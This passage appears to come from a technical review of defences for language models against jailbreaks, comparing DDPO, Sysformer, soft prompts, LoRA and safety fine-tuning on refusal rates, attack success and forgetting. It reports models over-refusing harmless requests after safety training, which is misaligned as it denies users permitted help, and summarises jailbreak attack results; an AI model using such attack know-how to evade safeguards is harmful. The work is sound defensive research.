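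The test set has only 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, 30% of JailbreakBench's 100 of each, so one request changes a refusal rate by 3.3 points. Phi-3.5-mini refused 27 of the 30 harmful requests with Sysformer and 5 with the fixed embeddings, which is a clear difference. Mistral refused 30 with Sysformer and 26 with the fixed embeddings. That gap could be due to chance, because if the two methods were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same one about one time in eight.

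The researchers also tried up to 256 combinations of loss weights and other settings and chose the one with the largest refusal gap. They don't say whether they measured that gap on separate validation data or on the test requests. Using the test requests would inflate the scores, especially for a method as sensitive to its settings as Sysformer was on some models.

The same comparison on StrongReject is somewhat more precise for harmful requests because the test set has 94 of them. Sysformer's refusal gap on Phi-3.5-mini was 52 points, compared with 20 for the fixed embeddings. On Mistral, the gaps were 90 and 80 points, respectively.

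The StrongReject result for the fixed embeddings on Llama-2 is probably a copying error, so it isn't good evidence that fixed embeddings made Llama-2 less safe. Refusals of harmful requests appear to fall from 99% to 40%, but 40% of 94 isn't a whole number. The refusal rates, safety scores and training settings are also all identical to those for Zephyr on JailbreakBench.

These comparisons mainly concern plain harmful requests. Sysformer gave little protection against jailbreaks until the researchers added some to its training data.

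Sysformer also adds computation at run time, in an amount that depends on the length of the system prompt. Sharma and colleagues report an overhead of 22 to 27 seconds on JailbreakBench, almost the same as for fixed embeddings. But fixed embeddings need almost no extra computation, so most of the overhead probably comes from the software used in the test.

Sysformer also prevents a provider from caching the system prompt, which could matter more in a deployed system. When every conversation starts with the same prompt, a provider can process it once and store the results. Sysformer changes the prompt for each request, so the model has to process it again every time. DDPO doesn't have this problem because its vector comes after the request.

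### Optimising the embeddings for each request

DDPO and Sysformer train a network in advance, then use it to produce vectors quickly. The method in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) needs no trained network. It adjusts the request's embeddings at run time, leaving the text unchanged, until the model's response is safe.

The model first writes a response, which OpenAI's Moderation API, an online service that detects harmful text, scores from 0 to 1 in each of several categories of harm. The method uses the highest of these scores. If it is 0.1 or more, the method adds small amounts of random noise to the request's embeddings and has the model write a response to each noisy version. The changes in the score show roughly which way to move the embeddings:

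g = average of [(new score − old score) / μ] × U

new embeddings = old embeddings − η · g/|g|

U is the random noise before scaling, μ sets how much of it the method adds, and η is the step size. Suppose the old score is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. If one noise pattern raises the score to 0.6 and another lowers it to 0.3, their weights are 1 and −2. The step moves the embeddings away from the first pattern and twice as strongly towards the second.

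The method repeats this up to ten times and keeps the embeddings close to the originals. In every case, replacing each adjusted embedding with the nearest real token recovered the original request.

On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the number of responses that the API flagged as harmful fell from 218 to 0 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 165 to 0 on Qwen3-14B and from 278 to 59 on Gemma-3-1B. These results are less impressive than they look, because the method keeps optimising until the same API gives a low score. An independent judge might still find some of the responses harmful.

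Optimising a prompt took 8 to 29 seconds on average, depending on the model and test set. On Llama-3.1 with the WildJailbreak attacks, it took 12.2 seconds. The API's response time accounted for only 1.7 of those seconds, although Saglam and Kalogerias describe it as the main bottleneck. Most of the rest was presumably spent generating responses, since a step with eight noise patterns needs at least nine.

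Only 218 of the 2,000 prompts needed optimisation on Llama-3.1, so the average delay per prompt was about 1.3 seconds. But the API has to check every response before the user sees it, so the system can't show an answer as the model writes it. DDPO avoids both delays because it does its optimisation during training.

Saglam and Kalogerias don't compare their method with a fixed prompt, so their results don't show how much input dependence contributes. They also don't test a simpler use of the same API, replacing every flagged response with a stock refusal, which would bring the number of flagged responses close to zero without any optimisation. Their method would be worth the extra time only if its replacement responses were more useful than a refusal, and they didn't measure this.

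## Comparison with safety fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

Obidov and colleagues present DDPO as a lighter alternative to safety fine-tuning, which they call costly and prone to catastrophic forgetting. A model forgets when training on something new changes the weights that an earlier ability relied on. But their experiments compare DDPO only with fixed prompts, so they don't measure its claimed advantage over fine-tuning.

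### How safety training changes weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from examples of the right answer. For a batch of harmful requests paired with refusals, the developer computes the gradient g, which lists how quickly the error would rise if each weight increased slightly. Training then takes a small step in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η · g(safety)

The number η sets the size of the step. Many of the same weights also take part in arithmetic, translation and other tasks, so the error on those tasks changes too. For a small step,

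change in reasoning error ≈ −η × [g(safety) · g(reasoning)]

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to explain why safety training can damage reasoning. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive and the safety step also reduces the reasoning error, but if they conflict, the error rises.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and g(safety) is (1, −1) while g(reasoning) is (1, 2). Their dot product is 1 − 2 = −1. With η = 0.1, the step lowers the safety error by about 0.2 and raises the reasoning error by about 0.1. If the training data contain only refusals, the loss does not measure this damage to reasoning, which can accumulate over many steps.

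Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning uses scores of the model's own answers. Both methods also change the weights, so they can cause the same conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

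LoRA restricts the change. It keeps each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + (α/r) · BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r is 1, B and A together have 8,192 trainable numbers, while W has 16.8 million. A rank-1 update can change the layer's output along only one direction, which limits both what the model can learn from the update and what the update can damage.

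### The two studies that Obidov and colleagues cite

Obidov and colleagues cite two 2023 papers for the risk that a model "loses performance on general tasks after safety alignment", but neither paper shows this.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models with one to seven billion parameters on five tasks in turn: simplifying text, empathetic dialogue, asking questions, writing explanations and writing headlines. They then tested abilities the training hadn't covered. BLOOMZ-7.1B's MMLU score fell from 33.1% to 25.6%, and LLaMA-7B's fell from 37.3% to 24.1%. Both final scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the models had lost nearly all the knowledge the test had detected.

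This is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning can cause forgetting, but none of the five tasks involved safety. Luo and colleagues also found that broader training offers some protection. The score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA-7B on the mixture with LoRA. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples instead of none, the model's score fell from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, from 34.8% to 34.6% on OpenBookQA and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA.

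The harm they found was over-refusal. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded alarming, such as where to "shoot a photo".

Forgetting was unlikely in their design because the model learned to follow instructions and to refuse at the same time, so the safety examples weren't changing a finished chat model. Training on ordinary instructions and using LoRA probably helped too. The result doesn't show that a separate safety stage is harmless, but it gives little evidence that safety training causes forgetting.

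### Reasoning models and the safety tax

Better evidence came later from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained all the weights of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 harmful requests for five passes, and compared two sets of refusals. In one set, every request got the same short thought followed by an immediate refusal. The other set, from the SafeChain dataset, included long written reasoning.

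The table shows accuracy on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader maths test (MATH500), along with the share of harmful requests the model answered.

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
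| Or long refusals | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points. They left the model worse at all three tests than it had been before it was trained to reason. The long refusals lowered average accuracy by only 7 points but were much less effective. On another model, LIMO-32B, they lowered the GPQA score by 8 points without reducing harmful answers at all.

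Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax, and the 2025 survey defines the term as a loss that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably" cause. The experiment doesn't establish that the loss is inevitable, because the training data contained no harmless problems and every short refusal came after almost no reasoning. The model may have learned to stop thinking early as well as to refuse, and the two effects can't be separated using the accuracy scores.

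The source of the training text may also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on the long refusals, which came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that text similar to a model's own output does less damage. In this case, though, it also did little for safety, as harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the loss. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. Another study found a better trade-off with shorter reasoning traces, so short traces alone probably don't explain the damage Huang and colleagues measured.

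LoRA offers a simpler remedy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same short refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original on maths, science and coding, with slight drops in some cases and gains in others. A rank of 1 was enough to achieve this.

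To explain this, they examined the changes that full fine-tuning had made to the 14-billion-parameter model. In most layers the changes had a stable rank, a measure of how many directions they substantially affect, of about 40 to 100. Refusal seems to need far fewer directions, so much of the change may have been unnecessary. In a simplified linear model, they derive this approximate relationship:

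loss of earlier ability ∝ excess rank / dimension of the earlier ability

The excess rank is how far the LoRA rank exceeds what the new task needs. If reasoning depends on many dimensions, a few extra ones in the LoRA update do little harm.

The same formula predicts that LoRA should protect simpler abilities less well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a model trained to follow instructions, and LoRA was no longer effective. This limits how far their result applies to DDPO, because all five models in the DDPO experiments are ordinary chat models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left out jailbreaks, which they consider a problem for other kinds of defence. They show that safety training against plain harmful requests can avoid most of the safety tax, but not that a rank-1 update would stop the attacks DDPO was built for.

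### Reinforcement learning that forgets less

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning consistently forgets less than supervised fine-tuning when both perform about equally well on the new task. It attributes the difference to how far training moves the model's output probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence:

KL = sum of p(old) × log[p(old) / p(new)]

Suppose a model answers a harmful request 89% of the time, refuses in its usual words 10% of the time and refuses in an unusual form of words 1% of the time. A developer can raise the total refusal rate to 91% in two ways:

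| Response | Before | Usual refusal reinforced | Unusual refusal taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Usual refusal | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Unusual refusal | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 1.82 | 2.22 |

Two fine-tuned versions of a model can refuse equally often, but the one that learned unusual wording differs more from the original. Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it rewards answers the model already produces, whereas supervised training pushes the model towards whatever wording the developer supplied.

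The choice of algorithm may matter less than the text the model is trained on. In *RL's Razor*, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with such data, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. Their correlation was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

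Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to safety directly. Their method first trains a model on 100 examples of reasoned refusals. It then mixes harmful requests with maths, coding and other problems, and corrects the safety gradient whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If c is the product of the two gradients and is negative, the correction is

new g(safety) = g(safety) − [c / |g(reasoning)|²] · g(reasoning)

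In the two-weight example, this changes the safety gradient from (1, −1) to (1.2, −0.6). Its dot product with the reasoning gradient is then zero, so a small step leaves the reasoning error almost unchanged. The safety error still falls by 0.18, compared with 0.20 without the correction.

SAVeR² was compared with STAR-1, a supervised method, and with PPO and GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, used here with a single reward for a safe response.

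| Training | Average safety score | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 |

Standard reinforcement learning lost 3 to 4 points of general ability, nearly as much as the supervised method. SAVeR² lost only 0.7 points on average, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which smaller gains elsewhere only partly offset. The gradient correction accounts for only part of the benefit. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

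Over-refusal was a larger problem. The untrained model refused 4.7% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, averaged over three tests. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when the training data included harmless requests of that kind. As in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, the model kept most of its abilities but refused more harmless requests.

Recent fine-tuning methods have therefore weakened the argument from forgetting. A defence that leaves the weights unchanged compares very well with full fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals, but its advantage is much smaller when the developer uses LoRA or includes other tasks in the training.

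### Direct comparisons with LoRA

Two studies compare learned prompts with LoRA as safety measures, though neither includes DDPO. Sharma and colleagues compared rank-16 LoRA, applied to every layer, with Sysformer, which adapts the system prompt to each request. The table shows refusal gaps in percentage points.

| Model | JailbreakBench, LoRA | JailbreakBench, Sysformer | StrongReject, LoRA | StrongReject, Sysformer |
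|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 73 | 77 | 73 | 62 |
| Llama-2-7B | 87 | 83 | 90 | 78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87 | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43 | 70 | 42 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 77 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

On JailbreakBench, Sysformer has the larger gap on four of the five models. But the test set has only 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, so its lead on Zephyr and its deficit on Llama-2 each amount to a single request. The difference is sizeable only on Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral.

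LoRA does better on StrongReject, where it leads on three models, ties on Mistral and trails on Phi-3.5-mini. Llama-2 refused all 94 harmful requests with LoRA and 76 with Sysformer. Sharma and colleagues write that Sysformer "either matches or outperforms" LoRA, but in their own results LoRA does better in four of the ten comparisons.

The training data can change whether Sysformer or LoRA ranks higher. When trained on JailbreakBench and tested on StrongReject, Sysformer had a gap of 77 points on Zephyr, compared with 73 for LoRA. The paper doesn't report results for a LoRA model trained the same way.

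These refusal rates also don't measure forgetting. To check general writing, Sharma and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar the models' responses were to reference answers. With Sysformer, the score fell slightly on Llama-2, from 0.849 to 0.841, and rose on Llama-3.1, from 0.833 to 0.847. They don't report this score for LoRA, so the study doesn't show which method better preserves a model's other abilities.

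Alfarra and colleagues compared their 100 fixed soft-prompt vectors with LoRA and with a steering vector added after layer 13. They used versions of Llama 3 with one and three billion parameters and weights compressed to four bits each. All three methods learned from the same guard model. They set the LoRA rank to 2 or 3 to match the number of trained parameters.

The soft prompts gave the safest responses on HarmBench at all seven learning rates Alfarra and colleagues tried, in some cases beating LoRA by more than 20 percentage points. The steering vector made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe. They argue that a steering vector has too little capacity and that LoRA interferes too much with a compressed model.

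The low rank alone doesn't explain LoRA's poor result, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a rank of 1 sufficient. But they used reasoning models, plain refusals and up to ten passes over the data, while Alfarra and colleagues used compressed models, a guard model's judgements and one pass. Any of these differences could have contributed to the poor result.

Alfarra and colleagues conclude that soft prompts offer a better balance of safety and usefulness than LoRA. Their comparison supports only the claim about safety, because they report no usefulness scores for LoRA. It is also weak evidence about DDPO, because the prompts are fixed and the models are much smaller than the ones Obidov and colleagues used.

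### Forgetting and interference

A soft prompt can't make a frozen model forget, because removing the prompt restores the original model exactly. But the prompt may interfere with the model's performance while it is present. Since a deployed defence is present for every request, users would experience this interference much like forgetting.

The MMLU scores that Obidov and colleagues report show how large the effect can be:

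| Model | No defence | Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Robust Prompt Optimization | Directed Representation Optimization | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 65.46 | 42.81 | 47.65 | 47.15 | 63.53 |
| Deepseek | 47.07 | 32.19 | 34.26 | 37.54 | 46.44 |
| Vicuna | 54.70 | 40.60 | 26.00 | 33.90 | 53.85 |
| Llama-2 | 50.21 | 38.11 | 39.25 | 33.90 | 50.07 |
| Openchat | 60.75 | 57.55 | 49.86 | 45.87 | 60.90 |

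DDPO lowers the average by 0.7 points, and the three fixed prompts lower it by 13 to 16. With Robust Prompt Optimization, Vicuna falls to 26.00, which is close to guessing. Its weights have not changed, so freezing the weights does not guarantee that a model stays capable.

The figures for the fixed prompts probably overstate the loss, since the papers that introduced Prompt Adversarial Tuning and Robust Prompt Optimization reported almost none on this test. DDPO's small loss doesn't depend on that comparison and is good evidence that the vector leaves short factual answers largely intact, at least when the questions look nothing like an attack.

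MMLU is a limited test of interference, however. Huang and colleagues found the safety tax on problems that need long chains of reasoning, and Obidov and colleagues report no results for mathematics, coding or long answers. DDPO's vector stays in the sequence throughout an answer, so a small disturbance could in principle affect many steps. But its share of attention may shrink as the answer grows, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

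Alfarra and colleagues tested their soft prompts on school maths (GSM8K) and on following precise instructions (IFEval). They trained the prompts with four objectives. Two, based on total variation and KL divergence, make the model imitate a system with a guard model attached. The perplexity objective trains the prompts to help the model predict the next token in the training text, and REINFORCE directly rewards responses that the guard model rates as safe.

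| Training objective | GSM8K | IFEval, all instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Total variation | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| KL divergence | 45.1% | 57.0% |
| REINFORCE | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.3% | 28.6% |

The model lost 4 points on GSM8K with total variation, the recommended objective, and 33 with perplexity. These versions all use the same kind of prompt and leave the weights unchanged, so the training objective accounts for most of the difference. REINFORCE preserved usefulness but did little to improve safety.

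One test can also miss side effects that another detects. The KL prompt barely affected IFEval scores, yet it was the version that led the model to refuse most of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal test. On the one-billion-parameter model, it made responses nearly as safe as the guarded system's but cut usefulness on MMLU by 20%. Alfarra and colleagues warn that MMLU scores are unreliable for such heavily compressed models and treat them only as a rough comparison.

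LoRA complicates the distinction between forgetting and interference. If the developer stores the added matrices separately, removing them also restores the original model exactly, so any loss they cause is technically interference. Even after full fine-tuning, a developer can restore a saved copy of the old weights. The methods therefore differ only in how convenient they are to reverse, and are better compared by how much ability the model retains while the defence is active.

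### What fine-tuning can teach

Fine-tuning can train a model to work out why a request is harmful, explain the danger and find a safe way to help, but DDPO's loss does not reward any of these.

SAVeR², for example, gives separate rewards for assessing the request's safety in the written reasoning, for keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, for making the two consistent, and for offering constructive advice with a refusal. A second language model grades each response on these points.

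SAVeR² improved DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that scores the reasoning separately from the final answer. The model's rate of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and its score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. A defence that only triggers refusals could improve the answer score while leaving the reasoning score unchanged. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

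Training the reasoning also seems to make refusals more reliable. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for assessing safety, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that training a model to identify the intent behind a request helps it handle unfamiliar wording.

Refusal learned from supervised examples can fail to generalise even to a simple change of phrasing. Bianchi and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and another to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in. The model trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often.

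DDPO has an advantage here because it reads a hidden state, which may represent both phrasings similarly. Its limitation comes partly from its training data. A developer could replace the fixed refusal with reasoned answers and train the same generator on those, though nobody has reported trying this with DDPO. How well this would work depends on what the frozen model can already do, since prompts are better at selecting existing abilities than at adding new ones. Genewein and colleagues note that changing the weights can alter how a network updates its internal state as it processes input, which makes fine-tuning more flexible.

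### Training, updating and removing a defence

Fine-tuning can be fast. Huang and colleagues trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 short refusals in ten minutes, but they used eight H200 processors and 414 gigabytes of memory. Reinforcement learning takes far more compute at scale. Sun and colleagues ran 500 training steps on 1,024 Ascend processors for the 671-billion-parameter model. Obidov and colleagues used a server with two A100 processors for models of up to 13 billion parameters and report no training time.

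LoRA removes much of DDPO's size advantage. The table gives estimates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, assuming two bytes per parameter. The LoRA column uses the setting Xue and Mirzasoleiman recommend, which is rank 1 in the feed-forward part of every layer.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 1 | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters trained | 8 billion | 1.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Storage | 16 GB | 3.5 MB | 8.4 MB |
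| Extra work per request | None | None once merged into the weights | About one more token |
| How to remove it | Reload the old weights | Drop or subtract the added matrices | Stop inserting the vector |

Longer soft prompts require more computation. The 100 vectors that Alfarra and colleagues used increased computation per token by about 9% on the three-billion-parameter model with 512 tokens of context, while adding the guard model increased it by 39%.

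When a new attack appears, a developer can retrain either a DDPO generator or a LoRA adapter without changing the original weights. Either update can affect how the model handles harmless requests, so it requires new tests for over-refusal and lost ability. DDPO may need less memory to train, but its generator works only with the kind of hidden states it was trained on. If the developer later fine-tunes the model for another purpose, those states may shift and the generator may need retraining.

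A developer can use DDPO together with safety fine-tuning. The Llama models that Obidov and colleagues tested had already gone through safety training, and DDPO further reduced attack success. A direct comparison is still missing. It would involve training the same chat model separately with DDPO and LoRA, using the same 50 jailbreaks and harmless examples, then measuring attack success, over-refusal and long reasoning for both.

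## Whether weakly aligned models benefit most

Obidov and colleagues write that DDPO outperforms fixed prompts "particularly on weakly aligned models", but they don't define weak alignment. Their example is Openchat, where the average attack success rate was 71% with one fixed prompt and under 1% with DDPO. Readers could also take the claim to mean that weakly aligned models gain the most protection, which is easier to show than that DDPO's advantage over fixed prompts is larger on these models.

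### What makes a model weakly aligned

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on each model without a defence.

| Model | Plain requests | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Average of all nine types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | 62.9% | 97.1% | 94.5% | 71.2% |
| Deepseek | 26.2% | 84.8% | 86.8% | 59.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.9% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 35.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.7% | 3.8% | 23.7% | 9.6% |
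| Llama-3 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 20.6% | 6.8% |

Openchat answers most harmful requests even when they are undisguised. Vicuna refuses nearly all plain requests, much as the Llama models do, but complies with most PAIR attacks and human-written jailbreaks. A defence for Openchat therefore has to make it refuse in the first place, while one for Vicuna has to keep its existing refusals working when an attacker rewords the request.

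The average also depends on the choice of attacks. Six of the nine types search for tokens, and these succeeded on Vicuna only 16 to 43% of the time. Averaging only plain requests, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks would put Vicuna at 52% instead of 35%. The ranking of the two Llama models also varies by attack. Llama-3 has the lower average attack success rate, but Llama-2 resists plain requests and PAIR slightly better.

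A system prompt can greatly reduce how often a model complies with harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from AdvBench to the same version of Openchat that Obidov and colleagues used. The model complied with 78 requests when it had no system prompt, but only 1 when it had Llama-2's official safety prompt. For Mistral-instruct-v0.2, the number fell from 51 to 3. Obidov and colleagues don't say which system prompt they used, if any, so Openchat's high score may be partly due to the lack of one.

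Researchers disagree about how to classify the same model. Zheng and colleagues use the developers' descriptions of how they trained each model, and single out Llama-2 and CodeLlama as having had extensive safety training, which the other six models, including Mistral-instruct-v0.2, usually lacked. Sharma and colleagues describe the same Mistral model as "already safety-tuned", based on its behaviour under a short system prompt that mentions safety. With that prompt, Mistral refused 83% of harmful requests and Phi-3.5-mini refused 10%. Any conclusion about whether weak models gain most therefore depends on which definition a researcher uses.

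### How much DDPO reduced successful attacks

Taking the average attack success rate as the measure of weakness gives these results for DDPO:

| Model | Before | After | Reduction in points | Relative reduction | Relative reduction if all models ended at 0.84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | 71.20% | 0.97% | 70.2 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Deepseek | 59.52% | 0.39% | 59.1 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Vicuna | 35.39% | 0.68% | 34.7 | 98.1% | 97.6% |
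| Llama-2 | 9.63% | 1.40% | 8.2 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3 | 6.77% | 0.77% | 6.0 | 88.6% | 87.6% |

Attack success rates fell by more percentage points in the more weakly aligned models, largely because those models started with higher rates. Every model ended near zero, so each reduction almost equals the starting rate. Llama-3 started at 6.77%, so its rate could not have fallen by more than 6.77 points. Any defence that worked equally well on all five models would produce the same order.

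The relative reductions are also larger for the weaker models, at 98 to 99% compared with 85 to 89% for the two Llamas. This too is mostly because the Llamas had lower starting rates, so a few remaining failures make up a larger share of them. The last column shows the relative reductions if every model had ended at 0.84%, the average of the five final rates, and these are close to the real ones.

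The final attack success rates are more informative, since the starting rates don't determine them. Out of 2,070 attacks, 8 succeeded on Deepseek, 14 on Vicuna, 16 on Llama-3, 20 on Openchat and 29 on Llama-2. This order has no clear relation to how vulnerable the models were originally. DDPO seems to bring models to roughly the same rate wherever they start, as one would expect if refusals depend mostly on the generator and little on the model's own safety training.

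The similar totals hide a difference between types of attack:

| Attacks that succeeded against DDPO | Openchat, Deepseek and Vicuna | Llama-2 and Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR and human-written jailbreaks | 31 of 1,380 (2.2%) | 6 of 920 (0.7%) |
| The six token-search attacks | 4 of 4,140 (0.1%) | 32 of 2,760 (1.2%) |

Against attacks in ordinary language, the weaker models remained about three times as vulnerable as the Llamas, though both rates are low. Token-search attacks succeeded more often on the Llamas, mainly because 26 of them succeeded on Llama-2. Obidov and colleagues don't discuss this or say whether they optimised the token sequences separately for each model, so the reason is unclear.

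DDPO provides little benefit to a strongly aligned model that receives only plain requests. On Llama-3, the success rate for such requests rose from 1.29% to 2.61%, the only increase among the 45 combinations of model and attack type. The increase may well be due to chance, because 2.61% is six requests out of 230 and the two rates probably come from different sets of prompts.

### The advantage over fixed prompts

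The paper's claim is about DDPO's advantage over fixed prompts. For each model, the table compares DDPO with whichever of the three published fixed prompts had the lowest attack success rate.

| Model | Best fixed prompt | Attack success | Benign pass rate | DDPO's lead in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openchat | Directed Representation Optimization | 62.9% | 98.0% | 61.9 points |
| Deepseek | Directed Representation Optimization | 40.1% | 95.4% | 39.7 points |
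| Vicuna | Robust Prompt Optimization | 3.0% | 11.8% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-2 | Robust Prompt Optimization | 3.5% | 70.0% | 2.1 points |
| Llama-3 | Directed Representation Optimization | 1.6% | 92.4% | 0.9 points |

DDPO's lead over fixed prompts is larger on weakly aligned models, and arithmetic explains only part of this. On Llama-3, the fixed prompt left so few successful attacks that DDPO could lead by at most 1.6 points. DDPO had room for a larger lead on Openchat and Deepseek only because the fixed prompts protected those models poorly, which the arithmetic does not explain.

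DDPO's small lead over the fixed prompt on Vicuna is misleading, because the fixed prompt achieved its low attack success rate by making the model refuse almost everything. Directed Representation Optimization left the model more usable, with a benign pass rate of 85.4%, but it let 16.2% of attacks through, 15.6 points more than DDPO.

The large leads are only as reliable as the results for the fixed prompts, and the results for Directed Representation Optimization on Openchat conflict. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on the same version of the model:

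| Test on Openchat-3.5-1210 | No defence | Directed Representation Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, Zheng and colleagues | 78% | 1% |
| Plain requests, Obidov and colleagues | 63% | 24% |
| GCG, Zheng and colleagues | 67% | 4% |
| GCG, Obidov and colleagues | 69% | 58% |

Differences between the attacks could explain some of the gap for GCG. Zheng and colleagues reused suffixes optimised on Llama-2, which may be easier to stop than suffixes optimised on Openchat. But plain requests involve no attack, so the gap there must come from the choice of requests, the judge or the prompt. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the Llama-2 safety prompt had already reduced compliance with plain requests to 1% before any optimisation. It would be surprising if further training from such a text produced a prompt that let 24% through, unless the setup had changed.

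If the result from Zheng and colleagues is more accurate, DDPO's lead against GCG on Openchat is about 4 points instead of 58. Its lead against other attacks would remain uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues didn't test PAIR or human-written jailbreaks. Obidov and colleagues found that 84% of each got past Directed Representation Optimization on Openchat.

Tests by Zheng and colleagues show that fixed prompts can also reduce compliance more on weaker models. On AdvBench, their learned prompt reduced compliance by 77 to 80 percentage points on two versions of Openchat and on Mistral-instruct-v0.1, by 27 points on Vicuna-7B and by 2 points on CodeLlama. Llama-2 complied with none of the requests even without the prompt.

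The best support for the claim comes from DDPO's own ablation, where it beat a fixed vector trained on the same data by 23 to 78 points on the three weaker models and by 8 to 12 on the Llamas. This comparison doesn't require reproducing someone else's method, although the fixed vector may have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. The size of the lead also doesn't exactly follow how weakly aligned a model is, since it was twice as large on Vicuna as on Deepseek.

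### Gains in helpfulness

A defence can also help a model by reducing false refusals. Llama-2 gained the most by this measure. Its benign pass rate rose from 69% to 93%, while the other four models changed by between −1 and +5 points. A different set of test prompts probably doesn't explain the rise, because the fixed vector and two of the published fixed prompts left Llama-2's benign pass rate at 68 to 70% on the same prompts that Obidov and colleagues used for DDPO.

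Suppose a service receives 1,000 sensitive requests, of which 100 are attacks and 900 are harmless but look suspicious. At the rates Obidov and colleagues report, adding DDPO to Openchat would stop about 70 more attacks but leave about eight more harmless requests without a helpful answer. Adding it to Llama-2 would stop only about eight more attacks but give helpful answers to about 215 more harmless requests. Which model benefits more depends on how much harm a successful attack can do compared with a false refusal.

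One way to combine the two rates is to subtract the attack success rate from the benign pass rate, which weights both errors equally. On this measure, Openchat gained 69 points, Deepseek 62, Vicuna 40, Llama-2 32 and Llama-3 9. The two most weakly aligned models still gained the most, but Llama-2 came close to Vicuna even though far fewer attacks succeeded against it without the defence.

### Sysformer's gains by model

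Sharma and colleagues tested Sysformer on a different mix of weakly and strongly aligned models. The table shows refusal rates on JailbreakBench, first with a short written system prompt and then with Sysformer.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gain in refusal gap, JailbreakBench | Gain in refusal gap, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% → 90% | 3% → 20% | 63 points | 34 points |
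| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 90% | 70% → 7% | 53 points | 45 points |
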